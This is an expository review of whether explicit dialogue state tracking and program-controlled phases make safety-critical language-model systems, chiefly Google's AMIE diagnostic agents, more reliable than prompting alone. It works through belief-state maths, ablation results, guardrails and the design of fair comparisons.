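# Explicit dialogue state and phase control compared with prompting alone in safety-critical language-model systems

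## What explicit state and phase control add to a prompted model

A dialogue state is a structured record of the current facts, open requests, rules and competing explanations in a conversation. Phase control means that something other than the model's free-form reply decides when the conversation moves from one stage to the next, such as from taking a patient's history to offering a diagnosis. Engineers built both into telephone booking systems long before chatbots could write fluent prose. Large language models made both seem optional, because a model can follow a page of instructions and hold a sensible conversation without a separate record.

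Researchers disagree about whether explicit state and phase control are still worth having where mistakes can cause serious harm. Google's AMIE team, which builds a research system for diagnostic conversations, thinks they are. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that an explicit state-aware layer on top of the model makes diagnosis more dependable than complex prompting alone. This hypothesis combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

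### Where a chat model keeps its state

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building a reply until the model produces an end marker. The system prompt is the first part of that text. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes it as an instruction that the software silently places before the user's text, so that the model receives "answer concisely" and a question about the capital of France as one string. System prompts can be long, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 runs to 1,700 words and covers tone, refusals and the length of bullet points.

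The model itself retains nothing from one turn to the next. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the entire conversation again with every request. A beta feature avoids this by letting Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests. According to the guide, a program may also insert assistant turns that the model never wrote and, with current models, add a new system instruction partway through the conversation. The program around the model is called the scaffold, and whoever writes it therefore decides what the model sees at each turn.

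A prompted model's state is only implicit in the transcript. Suppose a user with chest pain writes that it began an hour ago, then six messages later corrects this to last night. The transcript now contains both statements, but no separate field records the onset as last night, so the model has to work out which statement is correct every time it answers.

A prompted model can hold dialogue state internally even when the system doesn't store it explicitly. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) examined the internal activations of eight open models during booking dialogues. They found that after a user changes a value, the old and new values both remain readable in the activations and continue to influence what the model does. In the pattern they call "append, select, deploy", information accumulates, the model must select what currently applies, and it must then act on that selection.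 The model can forget a value, but it can also select the wrong one or fail to act on the right one, and a longer memory would not fix those two failures.

### Booking forms, flow charts and belief states

Older dialogue systems tracked state explicitly. A classic flight-booking program holds a frame, a form with slots for origin, destination, date and time, each with a question attached. It asks questions until the slots are full, then queries the database and reports the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system, and say it dominated the industry for over 30 years. The program updates the whole form after each turn. In a restaurant-booking system, if a user asks for a cheaper restaurant and then for Thai food downtown, the form contains price = cheap, food = Thai, area = centre, even though the second request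 didn't mention price. Researchers call this updating dialogue state tracking.

Control usually came from a finite-state machine, a flow chart in which each node is a stage with its permitted actions and each arrow is a user input that leads to another node. In *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit* (2000), Larsson and Traum proposed a more general information state, which can hold shared beliefs, a private agenda and a stack of questions under discussion. Explicit rules update it after each move in the dialogue. When the system asks "Where do you want to go?", a rule takes that item off the agenda and puts the question on the stack. When the user answers "Malvern", another rule removes the question and adds the answer to the shared beliefs. A flow chart is the special case in which the information state holds only the number of the current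 node. Converting a richer information state into a flow chart is hard, since its possible contents may not fit in a finite list of nodes. A design like AMIE's combines the two approaches, with a detailed patient record and a handful of phases.

Both approaches are brittle if the record is wrong, and on the telephone it often was. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put word error rates at 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, drew the general conclusion that the state of a spoken conversation "can never be known with certainty". The remedy was to stop storing one state and to store a probability for every possible state instead. This is the belief state, *b*. After the system takes action *a* and receives observation *o*, the new belief in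 each state *s′* is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

b(s) is the old belief in state *s*. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the situation changed from *s* to *s′* after the system's action *a*, and the sum covers every state *s* that could have led to *s′*. P(o | s′, a) is the chance of the system's latest observation *o*, given that action, if *s′* were true. The sign ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

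Suppose a caller wants to fly to either Boston or Austin, each equally likely at the start, and doesn't change her mind. The speech recogniser returns "Austin" 70% of the time when she wants Austin and 40% of the time when she wants Boston. When it returns "Austin", the products are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for Austin and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for Boston, so belief in Austin rises to 64%. She repeats herself and it returns "Boston", which has a 30% chance if she wants Austin and a 60% chance if she wants Boston. The products become 0.105 and 0.12, and Boston leads with 53%. A flow chart would have recorded Austin after the first answer and needed a special routine to undo it. Tracking the probabilities limits the damage from one recognition error, and a belief of only 53% is also a good reason to ask again before selling a ticket.

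Young and colleagues note that even a moderately sized system can have more than ten billion each of states, actions and observations. That is too many to compute over in full, so working systems tracked only the most likely states or split the state into nearly independent parts.

Language models were first used in this tradition to track dialogue state. In *Dialogue State Tracking with a Language Model using Schema-Driven Prompting*, Lee, Cheng and Ostendorf (2021) gave a model the dialogue and a description of one slot and had it write the slot's value, producing triplets such as (restaurant, area, centre). Their best version, small by present standards at 220 million parameters, got the complete state right in 57.6% of turns on MultiWOZ 2.2, a standard collection of about ten thousand written dialogues. This measure, joint goal accuracy, is strict because one wrong slot makes the whole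 turn count as wrong. General chat models then made it possible to generate replies directly from the transcript, without a tracker.

### A ladder of designs

Several designs fall between a prompt alone and a fully controlled system. Much confusion comes from comparing only those two extremes and crediting the difference to the designs in between. The designs below are listed in order of increasing outside control.

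| Design | Where the record is | What decides the next phase | What can stop a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | Transcript only | The model's reply | Nothing outside the model |
| Long prompt describing the phases | Transcript only | The model, guided by the description | Nothing outside the model |
| Self-written state | Text the model writes before answering | The model | Nothing outside the model |
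| Code-owned state | A program's store | The model | Nothing, though the program can reject a bad update |
| Program-controlled transitions | A program's store | The program, on stated conditions | The program can withhold the next phase |
| Binding gate | A program's store | The program | A check that blocks the action itself |

Suppose a hypothetical protocol requires the service to find out when the earlier caller's chest pain began, whether it spreads to her arm or jaw, whether she is short of breath, and whether she is sweating. The service must send her straight to the emergency services if any answer is alarming, and it may give no other advice until it has all four answers. She has corrected the time of onset and said that her breathing is fine. Now she writes that it must be heartburn and asks which antacid to buy.

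With a short prompt ("you are a careful medical assistant"), the model may ask about her arm and jaw, or it may suggest an antacid. A long prompt spells out the protocol, and a capable model will usually follow it. But she is pressing for an answer, the protocol is now many messages back, and only the model's own reading of the transcript can keep it from suggesting the antacid.

If the model must write out its state before replying, it produces something like "onset last night (corrected); breathlessness no; spread not asked; sweating not asked; possible causes heart, reflux, muscle." This lists the unasked questions just before the reply, which may well help. But the model may also write "sweating no" when nobody asked about sweating, and then treat that answer as fact. If it adds "heart 20%", that number is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it came from anything like the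 formula above.

When code controls the dialogue state, it can keep the model's invented answers out of the record. The model proposes an update, and the program checks for a message in which the caller gave that answer. If there is none, the slot stays empty. The program can also keep the first onset time on record, marked as withdrawn. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), a paper on coding dialogues, calls such an entry a tombstone. The item no longer applies, but its record remains so that a later return to it can be detected. The model can still give wrong advice when the record is correct, such as recommending an antacid.

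When the program controls transitions, the call stays in history-taking until all four slots are filled. The model receives only the instructions for that phase, but it still words the questions. Saab and colleagues' system divides the work similarly, and in its history phase it might request an ECG tracing for cardiac symptoms if the patient has one. A phase instruction is still text, however, and a model can give advice in a phase meant for questions. A binding gate checks the draft reply and holds it back if it contains such advice.

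The last two designs also introduce a danger that prompting alone does not. If the user suddenly writes that she cannot breathe, a program that keeps asking about sweating will do harm that an ordinary chatbot would probably have avoided. Designers therefore have to plan in advance how the program will leave each phase in an emergency.

Real systems mix these designs. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns customer-service policies into graphs. Before each of the agent's replies, a verifier, which is a separate model call, finds the first unmet step. A program stores the position in the graph. The system's gate is advisory because it removes only the first unauthorised account change in each turn and then lets the agent proceed. Kang and colleagues also built two simpler versions. One puts the graph in the agent's own prompt and has no verifier. The other keeps the verifier but replaces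 the graph with the raw policy text. Comparisons with versions like these are much more informative than a comparison between the designs at the top and bottom of the table.

### Three meanings of "better"

Claims that structure makes a system "more reliable" conflate at least three things. The first is task quality, such as ranking the correct condition high in the differential diagnosis or giving a customer the right refund. The second is following required procedure. A system can fail to do this and still get the answer right, for example by correctly guessing reflux without asking about jaw pain. The third is avoiding rare serious harm, such as sending a patient who is having a heart attack home with an antacid.

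A safeguard can make an agent better at refusing forbidden changes without making it better at completing permitted ones. Kang and colleagues ran an unguarded agent four times on each task in the airline part of a customer-service benchmark. It succeeded all four times in 18 of the 24 tasks that called for refusing a forbidden change, but in only 5 of the 26 that called for completing a permitted one. PolicyGuard, an earlier safeguard that checks each account change just before it happens, raised the refusal count to 24 and left the completion count at 5. With PolicyGuide, the counts were 22 and 9. These results favor PolicyGuard for an airline mainly concerned with preventing improper refunds and PolicyGuide for one mainly concerned with serving customers, but differences of two and four tasks are too small to be strong evidence.

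Neither count directly measures whether the agent followed the procedure. An action check detects a skipped step only if the step matters to the action under review, and in telephone support much of the required sequence (diagnose, instruct the customer, verify) may involve no account change by the agent. Finding skipped steps therefore requires someone to read the whole trace.

Few studies are large enough to detect rare harms. If a design fails dangerously once in 1,000 calls, a trial of 100 calls has about a 90% chance of showing no failures (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Even if a trial of that size shows none, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 3%. Such trials can support claims about average quality, but they provide almost no evidence about catastrophic failures. Assessing those requires reasoning from the design about which failures it makes impossible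 and which it only makes less likely.

### What a fair comparison requires

Scaffolds usually arrive with extra advantages, and an experiment that does not remove them measures the whole package. Four conditions matter most.

If the scaffold contains the protocol, the prompt-only baseline should contain it too. The PolicyGuide version with the graph in the agent's prompt meets this requirement. The opposite problem arises when a study gives the program a perfect record. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested an external ledger of the user's current formatting rules, compiled from the script that generated the conversation, which the paper rightly labels an oracle. A deployed tracker would have to infer the rules from the user's messages and would sometimes get them wrong.

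A fair comparison requires as much work on the baseline prompt as on the scaffold. A team may spend months tuning a scaffold but only an afternoon on the prompt it is compared with. Commercial system prompts run to well over a thousand words, so a three-sentence prompt is too weak a baseline. The team should revise the baseline prompt using the same practice conversations as the scaffold, and include its text in any published account.

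The prompted baseline should get a comparable amount of computation, perhaps through a second call in which it checks its own draft, because a verifier that runs before every reply gives a strong model another pass over the case. Kang and colleagues' version with raw policy text comes close to equal computation, since it keeps the verifier and its schedule and removes only the graph. Varshney and Yadav matched their ledger baselines for prompt length, which rules out length as the explanation for a difference but does not equalise the number of model calls.

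If a system's phases follow a checklist and a language model grades its conversations with much the same checklist, the overlap can inflate the system's scores. Programs grade more strictly when a requirement can be checked in code. *Dead text or binding clause?* uses one executable test per rule to check whether a later answer returns to something the user withdrew. Varshney and Yadav do the same, and count such relapses only for rules that the model's unconstrained answers satisfy by chance no more than 10% of the time. But no program can decide whether a consultation was clinically sound, so medical studies need clinicians who do not know which system they are grading.

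### The claim in five premises

The case for explicit state and phase control rests on five premises. Not every premise depends on the one before it. A gate could be useful even if the model tracks the conversation perfectly, and a record could be worthless if the model does not use it.

1. Models track state unreliably on their own. If a model working from the transcript alone always picks out the current facts, a separate record may still please an auditor but cannot improve the reply.

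2. A written state changes behaviour. This needs its own evidence, because knowing and obeying are separable. Varshney and Yadav trained models to list rules in force and rules withdrawn almost perfectly on familiar kinds of dialogue, and one of the models then followed the withdrawn rules about twice as often as before.

3. Tracked uncertainty improves questions. A ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities pays for itself only if the system asks something it would otherwise have missed, or stops asking at a better moment.

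4. Controlled transitions prevent procedural errors. They must also prevent more than they cause, which brings back the caller who cannot breathe while the program waits to hear about sweating.

5. The gains outlast model progress. Every experiment measures a scaffold around some particular model. If the next model no longer makes the mistakes that the scaffold repairs, what remains is the scaffold's cost and its own errors, except where even a very rare failure is bad enough to justify a check that seldom fires.

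## The medical consultation system behind the claim

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is the name of several systems. The claim about explicit state concerns the multimodal version of May 2025, which chats with patients by text and can interpret photographs, electrocardiograms and laboratory reports. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients, and one later study repeats the comparison with a plain prompt, using a newer model.

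The first version of the system, described in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024), handled only text. The model went through three steps before every reply. It first summarised the patient's symptoms and history, produced a differential diagnosis, listed missing information, and assessed its confidence and the urgency of the case. It then drafted a reply, which could include advice to go to an emergency room, and finally revised the draft. It gave its diagnoses once it was confident. The model therefore already wrote its own dialogue state, but nothing outside the model controlled the phases of the consultation.

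Saab and colleagues added a lasting record and a program that moves the consultation through phases. They concede that "a sophisticated system prompt alone" might go a long way towards imitating a clinician's interview. They expect their additions to do better by giving more control over the conversation, tracking the diagnosis and its uncertainty more reliably, and using images more deliberately. They present an ablation as validation of this hypothesis.

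### How a consultation runs

AMIE starts by opening a patient profile, a structured record of the main complaint and its course, the symptoms the patient has and doesn't have, past illnesses, family and travel history, and medications. The profile also lists knowledge gaps in order of priority. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the general-purpose model AMIE runs on, updates the profile as the patient answers. After the first few exchanges, the model drafts a differential diagnosis, which the patient does not see.

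A separate call to the model then decides whether to continue asking questions, based on whether the conversation and provisional diagnoses provide enough information for a reasonable differential diagnosis. If they don't, the system generates a question that targets the missing information and the uncertainty among the candidate diagnoses. It may ask for a photo of a rash in better light or for an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). When an image arrives, the instructions require the model to describe it in detail, for example the shape, colour and distribution of a rash, so that later reasoning can use these findings.

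The system begins the second phase by asking more questions to find evidence for or against the diagnoses on the hidden list. A further decision call determines when the list is solid enough to share. The patient then receives five to ten ranked conditions with the evidence for each, followed by a plan for tests or treatment. In the third phase, the system answers the patient's remaining questions until the conversation ends naturally. Afterwards, it fills in a questionnaire with a final differential, a management plan informed by web search, and the important findings from any images.

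On the ladder of designs, AMIE belongs with program-controlled transitions, but a model judges whether the conditions for a transition are met. In the chest-pain protocol, code can check whether four slots are full. Code cannot check in the same way whether a history is sufficient for a reasonable differential, so AMIE asks the same model that conducts the interview. Asking this separately may well produce a more careful answer than using one prompt to interview, judge and diagnose. But the answer is not independent of the interviewer, and a model that tends to settle on a diagnosis too early can make the same mistake in the decision call. In the published examples, the record labels a diagnosis "suspected" or "probable" and contains none of the numerical probabilities of a belief state.

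### Three patients and their records

The record worked much as intended for one patient with an itchy rash. She described a line of small, raised red spots on her hands that had spread to her waist and itched more at night. Her husband had begun to itch too. AMIE's hidden list of possible diagnoses had scabies first, then lice and contact dermatitis, and its knowledge gaps included the lack of images. AMIE asked for a photo, which confirmed the linear pattern, and scabies went from suspected to probable. AMIE then asked whether her husband had a similar rash, and she said he did.

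A well-prompted model might also have asked for the photo, but the record lets a reader see why the system asked. After receiving the photo, the system wrongly recorded "exact cause of the rash is unknown" as a resolved gap, although lice and dermatitis were still listed as possible causes. In her next message, the patient mentioned that she volunteered at a homeless shelter with a recent outbreak of lice.

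A second example went less well. A woman with fatigue and weight gain attached her blood results to her first message. AMIE acknowledged them, then asked four rounds of questions about her mood, skin, family, bowels and sensitivity to cold. It summarised the case without mentioning the results, and it still had thyroid function tests on its list of knowledge gaps. Its diagnosis was correct, but it discussed the thyroid values and closed the gap only when she asked it to go through her results. Those values pointed clearly to an underactive thyroid. The list of gaps also included bowel habits, although that entry already contained her answer.

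In a third consultation, a woman with small dented bumps on her forearm told AMIE that she went to public pools about twice a week and had not been around anyone with similar bumps. AMIE later named molluscum contagiosum, a harmless viral infection, as a possibility, and then asked about public pools and contact with anyone who had similar bumps, though she had already told it about both. When she asked if the bumps were contagious, AMIE said it would keep the question in mind while it reviewed everything, and answered it one message later. A physician who chatted with a patient actor about the same case asked for a photo in the first reply and reached the same diagnosis in far fewer turns.

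Saab and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often such lapses occur. They do show that a stored profile can be out of date, and that a model can ask again for facts the patient has already given. These two lapses wasted some time, but similar ones could do much more harm when a patient has mentioned a drug allergy.

### The ablation

Saab and colleagues tested their hypothesis by running the full system and a baseline, both using Gemini 2.0 Flash, through simulated consultations. The "vanilla" baseline had instructions for the medical domain but no explicit reasoning framework, phase transitions or uncertainty-driven questioning. A simulated patient answered according to a script, and an auto-rater given the correct diagnosis graded the results. Top-1, top-3 and top-10 accuracy are the shares of cases in which the correct condition appeared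 first, in the first three or in the first ten of the final differential. Each cell below gives the baseline's result first, then the full system's.

| Cases | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 | Information gathering (1 to 5) | Management plan (1 to 5) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (PAD-UFES-20) | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.79 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 4.00 → 4.05 | 4.14 → 4.18 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
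| Skin conditions (SCIN) | 0.49 → 0.54 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 3.99 → 4.02 | 3.60 → 3.89 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Clinical documents | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 4.00 → 4.17 | 4.48 → 4.57 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Heart tracings (PTB-XL) | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.32 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.61 | 4.00 → 4.03 | 3.60 → 3.64 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

All twelve accuracy figures rise, so the package as a whole probably helped this model diagnose. On clinical documents, it seems to have helped mostly by moving the correct condition to the top of the list, since the baseline already listed it in 96% of cases. On heart tracings, the full system listed the correct condition much more often, but its first suggestion was still wrong in 72% of cases. This may be because Gemini 2.0 Flash had only baseline ability to read ECGs from images, as Saab and colleagues found in separate perception tests.

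Saab and colleagues expected questions driven by uncertainty to produce better diagnoses, but the information-gathering scores give this explanation little support. If it were right, the interviews should have been noticeably better, yet on three of the four datasets the gain is 0.05 points or less on a five-point scale. The score may be the wrong measure, because it is based on open-ended questions, active listening and summaries, and a system can do all of that without finding the decisive fact. The patient scripts include details to reveal only when asked, so counting how many of those details each design obtained would be a more direct test.

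Some of the accuracy gain may also have come after the interview. The auto-rater took the diagnoses from the final questionnaire, which the full system writes using its stored profile and running differential. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give only the transcripts from both designs to one fresh model and ask it for a diagnosis. Better diagnoses from AMIE's transcripts would mean that it asked better questions; otherwise, the gain came from the extra reasoning outside the conversation.

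The hallucination results count most against the hypothesis. The auto-rater counted a hallucination when the system mentioned information the patient had not provided, recalled something incorrectly, claimed access to records it didn't have or named a medicine that does not exist. Reliable tracking should make the first two of these rarer, but on clinical documents the rate rose from zero to 4% with state-aware reasoning. A rate of 4% of conversations is not negligible in a medical system, although Saab and colleagues describe the rates that way while acknowledging that they are sometimes higher with state-aware reasoning. An invented entry in the profile could mislead every later call, or the additional calls might create more opportunities for mistakes. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

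### What the baseline lacked

The hypothesis compares a program that enforces the phases with a long, complex prompt that describes them, but the ablation did not test such a prompt. A strong baseline would spell out the phases in its instructions, tell the model to keep track of what it doesn't yet know, and warn it against diagnosing too early. "Domain-specific instructions" could describe almost any prompt weaker than that. Saab and colleagues withhold their prompts, partly because of the safety implications of unsupervised medical use. That concern is reasonable, but without the prompts, outsiders can't judge how much work went into the baseline.

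The full system also made more model calls, because it updated a profile, drafted diagnoses, decided whether to continue and generated questions in separate steps. No prompted arm had as many calls, so the gain might come from extra computation that would have helped in almost any arrangement. The ablation removed the entire framework at once, so it does not show how much the record, the phases or the hidden differential each contributed.

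The simulated patients were instructed to answer truthfully, concisely and politely, and to release information gradually. They had no reason to contradict themselves or withdraw an earlier statement, which is when a separate record ought to be most useful. The ECG dataset used for the heart cases supplied only age and sex, so Gemini 2.0 Flash invented plausible symptoms and medical histories, and thus helped to write the cases it later diagnosed. Saab and colleagues also varied the patients' personalities, demographics and wording, and AMIE's results stayed stable. They compared AMIE only with itself in that test, so it does not show whether the baseline would have been any less stable.

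Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the auto-rater. Saab and colleagues found that it agreed with a specialist physician's ranking of conversations about as well as a second specialist did. That is useful evidence, but the conversations came from an earlier text-only study of AMIE and physicians, so the check did not cover conversations with images or comparisons between two versions of the same model. I worry least about the accuracy columns, where the auto-rater only had to match a diagnosis to a known answer, and most about the small differences on the five-point scales.

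The results have no separate column for missed emergencies. The management score includes whether the system sent urgent cases to an emergency department, but averages this with everything else about the plan. If a design missed an emergency in one conversation out of fifty and lost four points each time, its average would fall by only 0.08, less than the improvement on clinical documents. A design could therefore miss more emergencies and still score higher, so the ablation is poor evidence for or against a design's safety.

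### Why beating physicians does not settle it

Most of the article concerns a trial comparing AMIE with primary care physicians. Patient actors played 105 scenarios, each time consulting both AMIE and a physician by text chat without knowing which was which. Three specialists graded every conversation. AMIE did better than the physicians on 29 of 32 general measures and on 7 of 9 measures of how well it handled images and documents. Its diagnoses were also more accurate overall, but when the team analysed the three kinds of case separately, the difference was statistically significant only for clinical documents.

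This trial has human graders and a serious comparison group, but no arm tests Gemini 2.0 Flash with a prompt alone. The results therefore don't show whether a prompted model would also have beaten the physicians. The physicians also worked through a chat window, which Saab and colleagues acknowledge may have held them back.

The missing arm matters particularly for the result that diagnostic accuracy suffered less for AMIE than for physicians when specialists spotted a reported image finding that wasn't in the image. Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's structured reasoning or repeated checks may help it recover from such errors. A simpler explanation could be that Gemini recovers well by itself. In another experiment, AMIE with dialogue diagnosed better than the model did from images alone. This shows that asking questions helps, but it has the same limitation, because a prompted chatbot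 can ask questions too.

Saab and colleagues also note that AMIE's phase structure may be too rigid for it to respond well if a patient mentions an allergy after receiving the plan. They suggest more fluid transitions for such cases.

### The comparison on newer models

A later AMIE study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its system uses one agent to talk to patients over several visits and another to plan their tests and treatment. The supplement reports an ablation with three models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, a version of that model with additional medical training, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model ran the conversation from a basic prompt and with a chain of reasoning calls that updated an internal state, in both cases with and without the planning agent.

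Every configuration was tested on the same 100 simulated patients, with three visits each. An auto-rater built on Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each visit as acceptable or not on 25 criteria. The table below shows results for six of those criteria, without the planning agent. Each cell gives the result for the basic prompt first and the reasoning chain second.

| Share of visits rated favourably | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
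|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 0.643 → 0.827 | 0.950 → 0.963 |
| Confirms the patient's understanding | 0.627 → 0.757 | 0.887 → 0.963 |
| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 0.670 → 0.820 | 0.913 → 0.963 |
| Most probable diagnosis | 0.877 → 0.890 | 0.960 → 0.960 |
| Appropriate management plan | 0.777 → 0.820 | 0.950 → 0.947 |
| Appropriate escalation | 0.903 → 0.933 | 0.980 → 0.977 |

The reasoning chain helped nearly everywhere with the older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the study describes the benefits with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash as "generally far less pronounced". The criterion closest to safety is escalation, the choice of how urgently to send a patient for further care. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the chain reduced the number of visits rated poorly on escalation from 29 to 20 out of 300. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number went from 6 to 7, which is not a meaningful difference.

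The gains that remain on the newer model are mostly in how it conducts the consultation. All nine criteria for management reasoning, such as weighing options and involving the patient in decisions, improved at least slightly. Of the nine criteria for the diagnosis and plan themselves, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, none by more than 0.007. Adding the planning agent made little difference. With both additions, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a favourable rating for its management plan in 93.7% of visits, compared with 95.0% with the basic prompt.

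This experiment fixes some weaknesses of the 2025 ablation. It rates escalation separately and varies the components, and its supplement includes the prompts for the reasoning chain and state updates. It still uses simulated patients, an automatic grader and a basic prompt as the baseline. It also tests internal state and extra calls together, so it cannot isolate the effect of phase control. The grading is also lenient, since "fair" performance counted as favourable on the management-reasoning criteria. This leaves little room for a strong model to improve and may hide real gains. Even so, the added structure did not outperform this weak baseline on diagnosis or escalation with the newer model.

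The largest recent gain for an AMIE scaffold comes from a system designed for a different problem, live video consultations. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this version of AMIE, which is built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A Talker agent has to reply within seconds, so it gets very little computation and only the last five seconds of video, along with the full dialogue history. In the background, a Planner agent maintains the patient summary, the differential, the management plan and a list of milestones, such as finding out exactly when chest pain began. A Perception agent logs visual and audio observations, so that a cough at the start of the call remains available later.

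In simulated consultations across 20 scenarios, the full system scored 87% on case-specific checklists and the Talker alone scored 71%. On single-turn tests of perception and reasoning, the scores were 59% and 42%, and adding only the Perception agent to the Talker raised its score to 58%. The Talker was designed to reason only briefly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Planner helps because it keeps a record or because it has time to reason.

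For a live call, that distinction may matter less. An earlier version that ran its agents one after another took 21.4 seconds per turn on average, and the new one takes 2.6. A background planner lets the system plan while the conversation continues, which a prompt alone cannot do. But the Talker may be working from a state that is several seconds old, since the Planner runs at most once every 10 seconds. Nagda and colleagues handle such discrepancies with instructions in the Talker's prompt. In their trial with patient actors, physicians grading the calls gave AMIE 83% on the checklists and human physicians 68%, but they also noted cases in which AMIE failed to advise patients about warning signs. That trial had no Talker-only arm either.

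### Gates, supervisors and real patients

Two other AMIE studies put people or checks between the model and the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. It has three phases (intake, testing the candidate diagnoses, and a conclusion), each with its own system prompt. The first two phases end when the agent has enough information or reaches a maximum number of turns. Code can enforce the turn limit as a hard condition, unlike a judgement about whether the information is sufficient.

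A separate guardrail agent checks every reply for a diagnosis or treatment recommendation and can remove any it finds, though it can misjudge a sentence. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message for the patient. A physician reviews and edits both, and the patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician approves the message or arranges a follow-up. The physician's approval is a fully binding gate, but it catches only the errors the physician notices. Vedadi and colleagues reproduce one note that does not mention that the patient might need hospital care.

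Across 60 simulated cases, g-AMIE did better than physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restrictions. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the clinicians were not used to this arrangement and that the results probably understate what they can do. They did not compare g-AMIE with a model that was only prompted not to give advice, so the study does not show how many violations the guardrail agent prevented.

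Between April and November 2025, 100 adult patients at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro before an urgent care appointment (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). The consultation now had five phases: intake, history, validation of the diagnosis, delivery of the assessment and wrap-up. Two changes address weaknesses of the earlier design. Before giving its assessment, AMIE summarises its understanding and invites the patient to correct any errors. During the wrap-up, it can in some cases revise the assessment to account for information the patient disclosed late.

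A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk of harm, became seriously distressed by the interaction or asked to end it. No one had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the eventual diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75%. Those figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the treating clinicians received its list before the appointment and could have followed it. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the overall quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

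The absence of safety stops is reassuring for this use, but clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care, and the study also left out pregnant patients and mental health complaints. A trial of 100 conversations is too small to detect rare failures. The study had a single arm, so it does not show how Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done with a good prompt and the same physician watching.

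## How well a model tracks a conversation without a separate record

The case for a separate record starts from the premise that a model loses track of facts when it has only the transcript. Researchers have tested this by examining models' activations during a conversation, and by spreading a task over several messages and counting the extra errors. Both methods reveal failures, but how often they occur depends heavily on the model and on what the user does.

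### Reading the state from activations

At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact about the conversation from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on conversations it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the fact in a form that a simple calculation can extract. Dokme and Heck mainly used linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations. They focused on the last position before the model writes a database query, the point at which it acts.

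At that position, the probes could usually identify the active topic, such as hotels or restaurants. They scored 0.926 to 0.976 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. They scored lower, 0.752 to 0.808, at identifying which slots the user had filled, such as price or area.

Exact values were much harder to read from the activations at the point of action. In 3,255 test cases where the user had stated a value exactly three turns earlier, probes identified it with an accuracy of 0.961 to 0.993 at the user's words, but only 0.182 to 0.313 at the point of action. For example, the activations there would typically show that the user had a price in mind, but not that she had asked for somewhere cheap.

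The high figures are unsurprising because activations at the word "cheap" reflect that word, and later text cannot change them. The low figures are less serious than they seem, because probe accuracy rose to between 0.618 and 0.942 when Dokme and Heck put the slot's name in the query, so that the model only had to supply the value. The models apparently retrieve many values only when a query requires them.

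Looking up a slot's value late does no harm if the slot has had only one value, but a correction leaves two values in the transcript. In 304 cases where a user changed a value, probes could still identify the old value where the user first stated it (0.868 to 0.898) and the new value where the user gave the correction (0.885 to 0.941). At the point of action, a probe choosing which of the two values now applied was right 48% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

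### Blocking and swapping what the user said

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Dokme and Heck also intervened in the models' computations. They masked attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, so that later positions could not draw on the words where the user stated a value. The models' accuracy in choosing the correct value fell from 0.473–0.605 to 0.202–0.239. Masking equally long stretches of other text had almost no effect.

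They also swapped activations between dialogues that differed in a single value, for example inserting the activations for "expensive" where the user had said "cheap". The models then wrote the swapped-in value 58% to 67% of the time, up from about 10%. The original mention therefore strongly influences the answer, even several turns later.

Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues to test whether a value stops influencing a model once the user replaces it. Both dialogues in a pair contained the same two values in the same places, and only the closing instruction determined whether the first value still applied. Masking the first value reduced the model's preference for it by an average of 14.66 units of log-probability when it still applied, and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. The correction reduced the first value's influence by more than half, but a good deal remained.

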